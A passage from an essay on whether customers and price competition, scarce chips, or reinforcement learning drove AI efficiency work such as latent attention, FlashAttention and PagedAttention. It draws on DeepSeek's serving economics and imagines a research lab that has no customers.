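This is a founder's account of a success, and it is incomplete. Latent attention helps mainly when the model generates text, not during pretraining, so the "limited resources" must have included the chips needed to run the model. DeepSeek evidently wanted cheap inference, even if it wasn't trying to win customers.

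### How far DeepSeek depended on sales

DeepSeek sold a service from early on. V2 cost about 1 yuan per million tokens, roughly a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B. Liang said the price left a small profit, and that the company's principle was not to subsidise its service or make excessive profits. He was surprised when ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices in response. He said cloud services were not the main goal. Fortune (2025) likewise reported that DeepSeek had spent two years on research without relying solely on consumer products for revenue.

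DeepSeek's service became much larger after R1 made the company famous in January 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek calculated in February that an average day's use would bring in $562,027 at R1's full rates, a profit margin of 545%. Actual revenue was lower because not all use was billed at those rates. The margin implies a daily cost of about $87,000, enough to rent 1,800 GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour each. In two months, serving would use as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining did. By then DeepSeek had a strong reason to reduce serving costs, but it had already introduced latent attention the year before.

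More recent evidence comes from a leaked recording, which Liang has not confirmed, of his meeting with investors in 2026. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says that a new model must first help DeepSeek itself build the next one faster. But he rejects a comparison with Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, because DeepSeek has to earn money to survive. He hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year. ChinaTalk adds that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products the year before.

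DeepSeek's published reasons are mixed in the same way. *DeepSeek-V4* justifies more efficient attention as a step towards longer reasoning, longer tasks and eventually models that learn as they work, none of which requires paying customers. But DeepSeek cited deployment costs for its 4-bit weights and later for V4.1-Flash.

### Two inventions from universities

University researchers have few chips and do not serve models to millions of people, so their work might show which techniques people develop without commercial pressure. They made two of their best-known contributions for quite different reasons.

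Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, wanted faster training and longer texts. They had noticed that many earlier methods reduced the number of operations without saving any time, because the chip spent most of its time moving data. FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than ordinary attention but far less data movement:

| Attention in GPT-2 medium, forward and backward pass | Ordinary | FlashAttention |
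|---|---|---|
| Billions of operations | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

"FlashAttention" presented its method as a way to reach new capabilities as well as to train models faster. Using sequences of 16,000 tokens, it produced the first transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test of whether two points in an image are connected, scoring 61.4% where guessing gives 50%. Neither this result nor the faster training depended on having customers.

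The other contribution was a direct response to the cost of commercial services. Kwon, Li and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, wanted to reduce the cost per request. Their 2023 paper, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, pointed out that cloud companies were racing to sell language models and cited an estimate that one request could cost ten times as much as an ordinary web search.

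Earlier software wasted memory by reserving one continuous stretch for each request's KV cache, long enough for the longest possible answer. In the PagedAttention paper's tests, only 20% to 38% of that cache memory held actual tokens. PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory, and assigns a new block only when the text needs it. Several answers to the same prompt can also share the prompt's blocks.

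"Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention" gives the example of a 13-billion-parameter model that needs 800 kB of cache per token, so reserving room for 2,048 tokens takes 1.6 GB per request. A 40 GB chip has about 12 GB left for the cache, enough for seven such requests. If the average request uses only 500 tokens, paging makes room for about 30. In practice, the paper's software, vLLM, served two to four times as many requests as the best existing systems at the same response speed.

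Commercial demand can guide research even at universities with no product to sell. Without chatbots, Kwon and colleagues would have had no expensive public services to improve. Reinforcement learning would eventually have created a similar problem, because its rollouts also vary in length and often share a prompt, but large-scale training of that kind came later.

Universities also cannot test every idea at full scale. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind latent attention took about 250 times as much computation as those behind FlashAttention. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed, that is roughly 100,000 GPU-hours compared with 400. At $2 an hour, the latent attention experiments would cost about $200,000, which is a lot for a university group but little for a company or a national laboratory.

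### A laboratory without customers

Suppose a government gave a laboratory as many chips and researchers as a leading company has, but did not let it sell anything. The following claims about such a laboratory are inferences. Bell Labs is only a loose precedent because, although it did not have to sell its own inventions, it belonged to a company with millions of telephone customers.

A laboratory without products would still have every reason to make training cheaper. It would also need a great deal of inference for reinforcement learning rollouts, distillation and agents that help its researchers, so its incentive to make inference cheaper could still be strong. In the first half of 2026, halving the cost of inference would have saved Anthropic about $1.2 billion on serving paying customers. It would have saved the same amount on research if inference took up about 41% of research computing.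 Generation takes up more than half of a typical reinforcement learning step, but Anthropic does not publish how much of its research computing goes to reinforcement learning.

The table shows what might happen to particular techniques.

| Technique | Reason to develop it without customers | What would be weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Better models for the same training compute | Little |
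| Low-precision arithmetic | Faster training and rollouts | The early reason to build inference chips |
| Smaller KV caches | More and longer rollouts at once | The need for them before reinforcement learning grew |
| Speculative decoding | Faster rollouts and internal agents | The need to answer each user quickly |
| Distillation | Merging specialists | The need for small, cheap models |

Speed would matter less to this laboratory than to a company with a chatbot. A chatbot user notices a delay of a few seconds, but a rollout can take longer if the chips stay busy. The laboratory could therefore use very large batches, which reduce the benefit of speculative decoding. Slow rollouts would still be a problem when the rest of the training step had to wait for them.

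A government laboratory would also lose information from users. Dean told Latent Space that people ask for harder things as models improve, and that Google learns from their requests where its models fail. He said he now asks for much more complicated coding work than he did a year earlier. The laboratory could recruit testers or lend its models to other agencies, but a few thousand staff would probably produce a narrower range of requests than hundreds of millions of customers.

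Price competition would disappear as well. A project with a fixed budget still gains from efficiency, because it can run more experiments on the chips it frees up. But it would not lose customers to a rival if it left a wasteful system running for another six months. Whether managers would press as hard for savings depends on how the government funds the project. If the project always receives more chips on request, they could face less pressure to save than managers at a private company.

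### Weighing the two cases

The published arguments that efficiency would have improved without products rest on scarce chips and cheap experiments. Liang also told investors, when asked about China's advantages, that American developers had not learned to control costs because "they don't have to do it". If customers were the main source of pressure, the companies with the most traffic should have put the most effort into efficiency. In 2024 OpenAI and Google had far more users than DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek published one of the most effective ways to shrink the KV cache.

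That inference is weak because OpenAI and Google may have used comparable methods without publishing them. OpenAI did find large savings when it needed them in the summer of 2026. Liang was also asking for money when he made the claim. Chip scarcity and expensive serving also overlap as explanations. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* notes that the restrictions did not stop Chinese laboratories from building competitive models but may make it harder to deploy them at scale. A company with many customers and few chips faces both pressures, and a method that helps with one usually helps with the other.

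Kwon and colleagues stated a commercial motive, as Google's engineers had earlier for distillation and the first TPU. Many other techniques also appeared before ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence that products were unnecessary, because Google was already serving neural networks to huge numbers of people. A world without any AI products would also have lacked voice search and machine translation.

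Products also pay for research, and this may matter more than any single technique. Without the prospect of customers, investors would have less reason to fund large training runs, and saving a given percentage of a smaller budget is worth less. A government could replace the money, but perhaps few would be willing to. But this argument concerns the value of having customers, not the pressure to serve them cheaply, since a developer with very high margins could fund the same research without trying to reduce its serving costs.

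### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could compare the amount of efficiency work before and after price wars and chip restrictions. The competing explanations make different predictions:

| Main source of pressure | Work on cheaper decoding should grow | Work on cheaper training |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and price competition | After price wars, at companies that sell tokens | Should change little |
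| Scarce chips | After restrictions, at the affected companies | Should grow there too |
| Reinforcement learning | As rollouts take up more of the budget, even with few customers | Should change little |

A simple comparison would be misleading because efficiency can cause a price war, as DeepSeek's did in May 2024. DeepSeek's competitors are more informative because they did not cause the fall in prices, much as the inventors Popp studied did not cause the rise in energy prices. If ByteDance and Alibaba moved more researchers to decoding in the following year, while laboratories that sold little did not, that would be good evidence for commercial pressure.

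The effects of chip restrictions are also hard to separate from those of a lack of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing at Chinese laboratories, especially startups, to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba faces the same controls as the startups but has far more money, and plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Comparing it with the startups would help separate the two causes.

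Such a study would need to account for new ideas, as Popp did with citations. Work on KV caches might increase after a price war simply because latent attention had opened up a promising line of research. The study would also need records of what closed developers do, since published papers show only part of their work. The most useful would be dated internal records showing how many engineers and chips a company assigned to serving, why it approved each project, and whether the resulting software later went into training.
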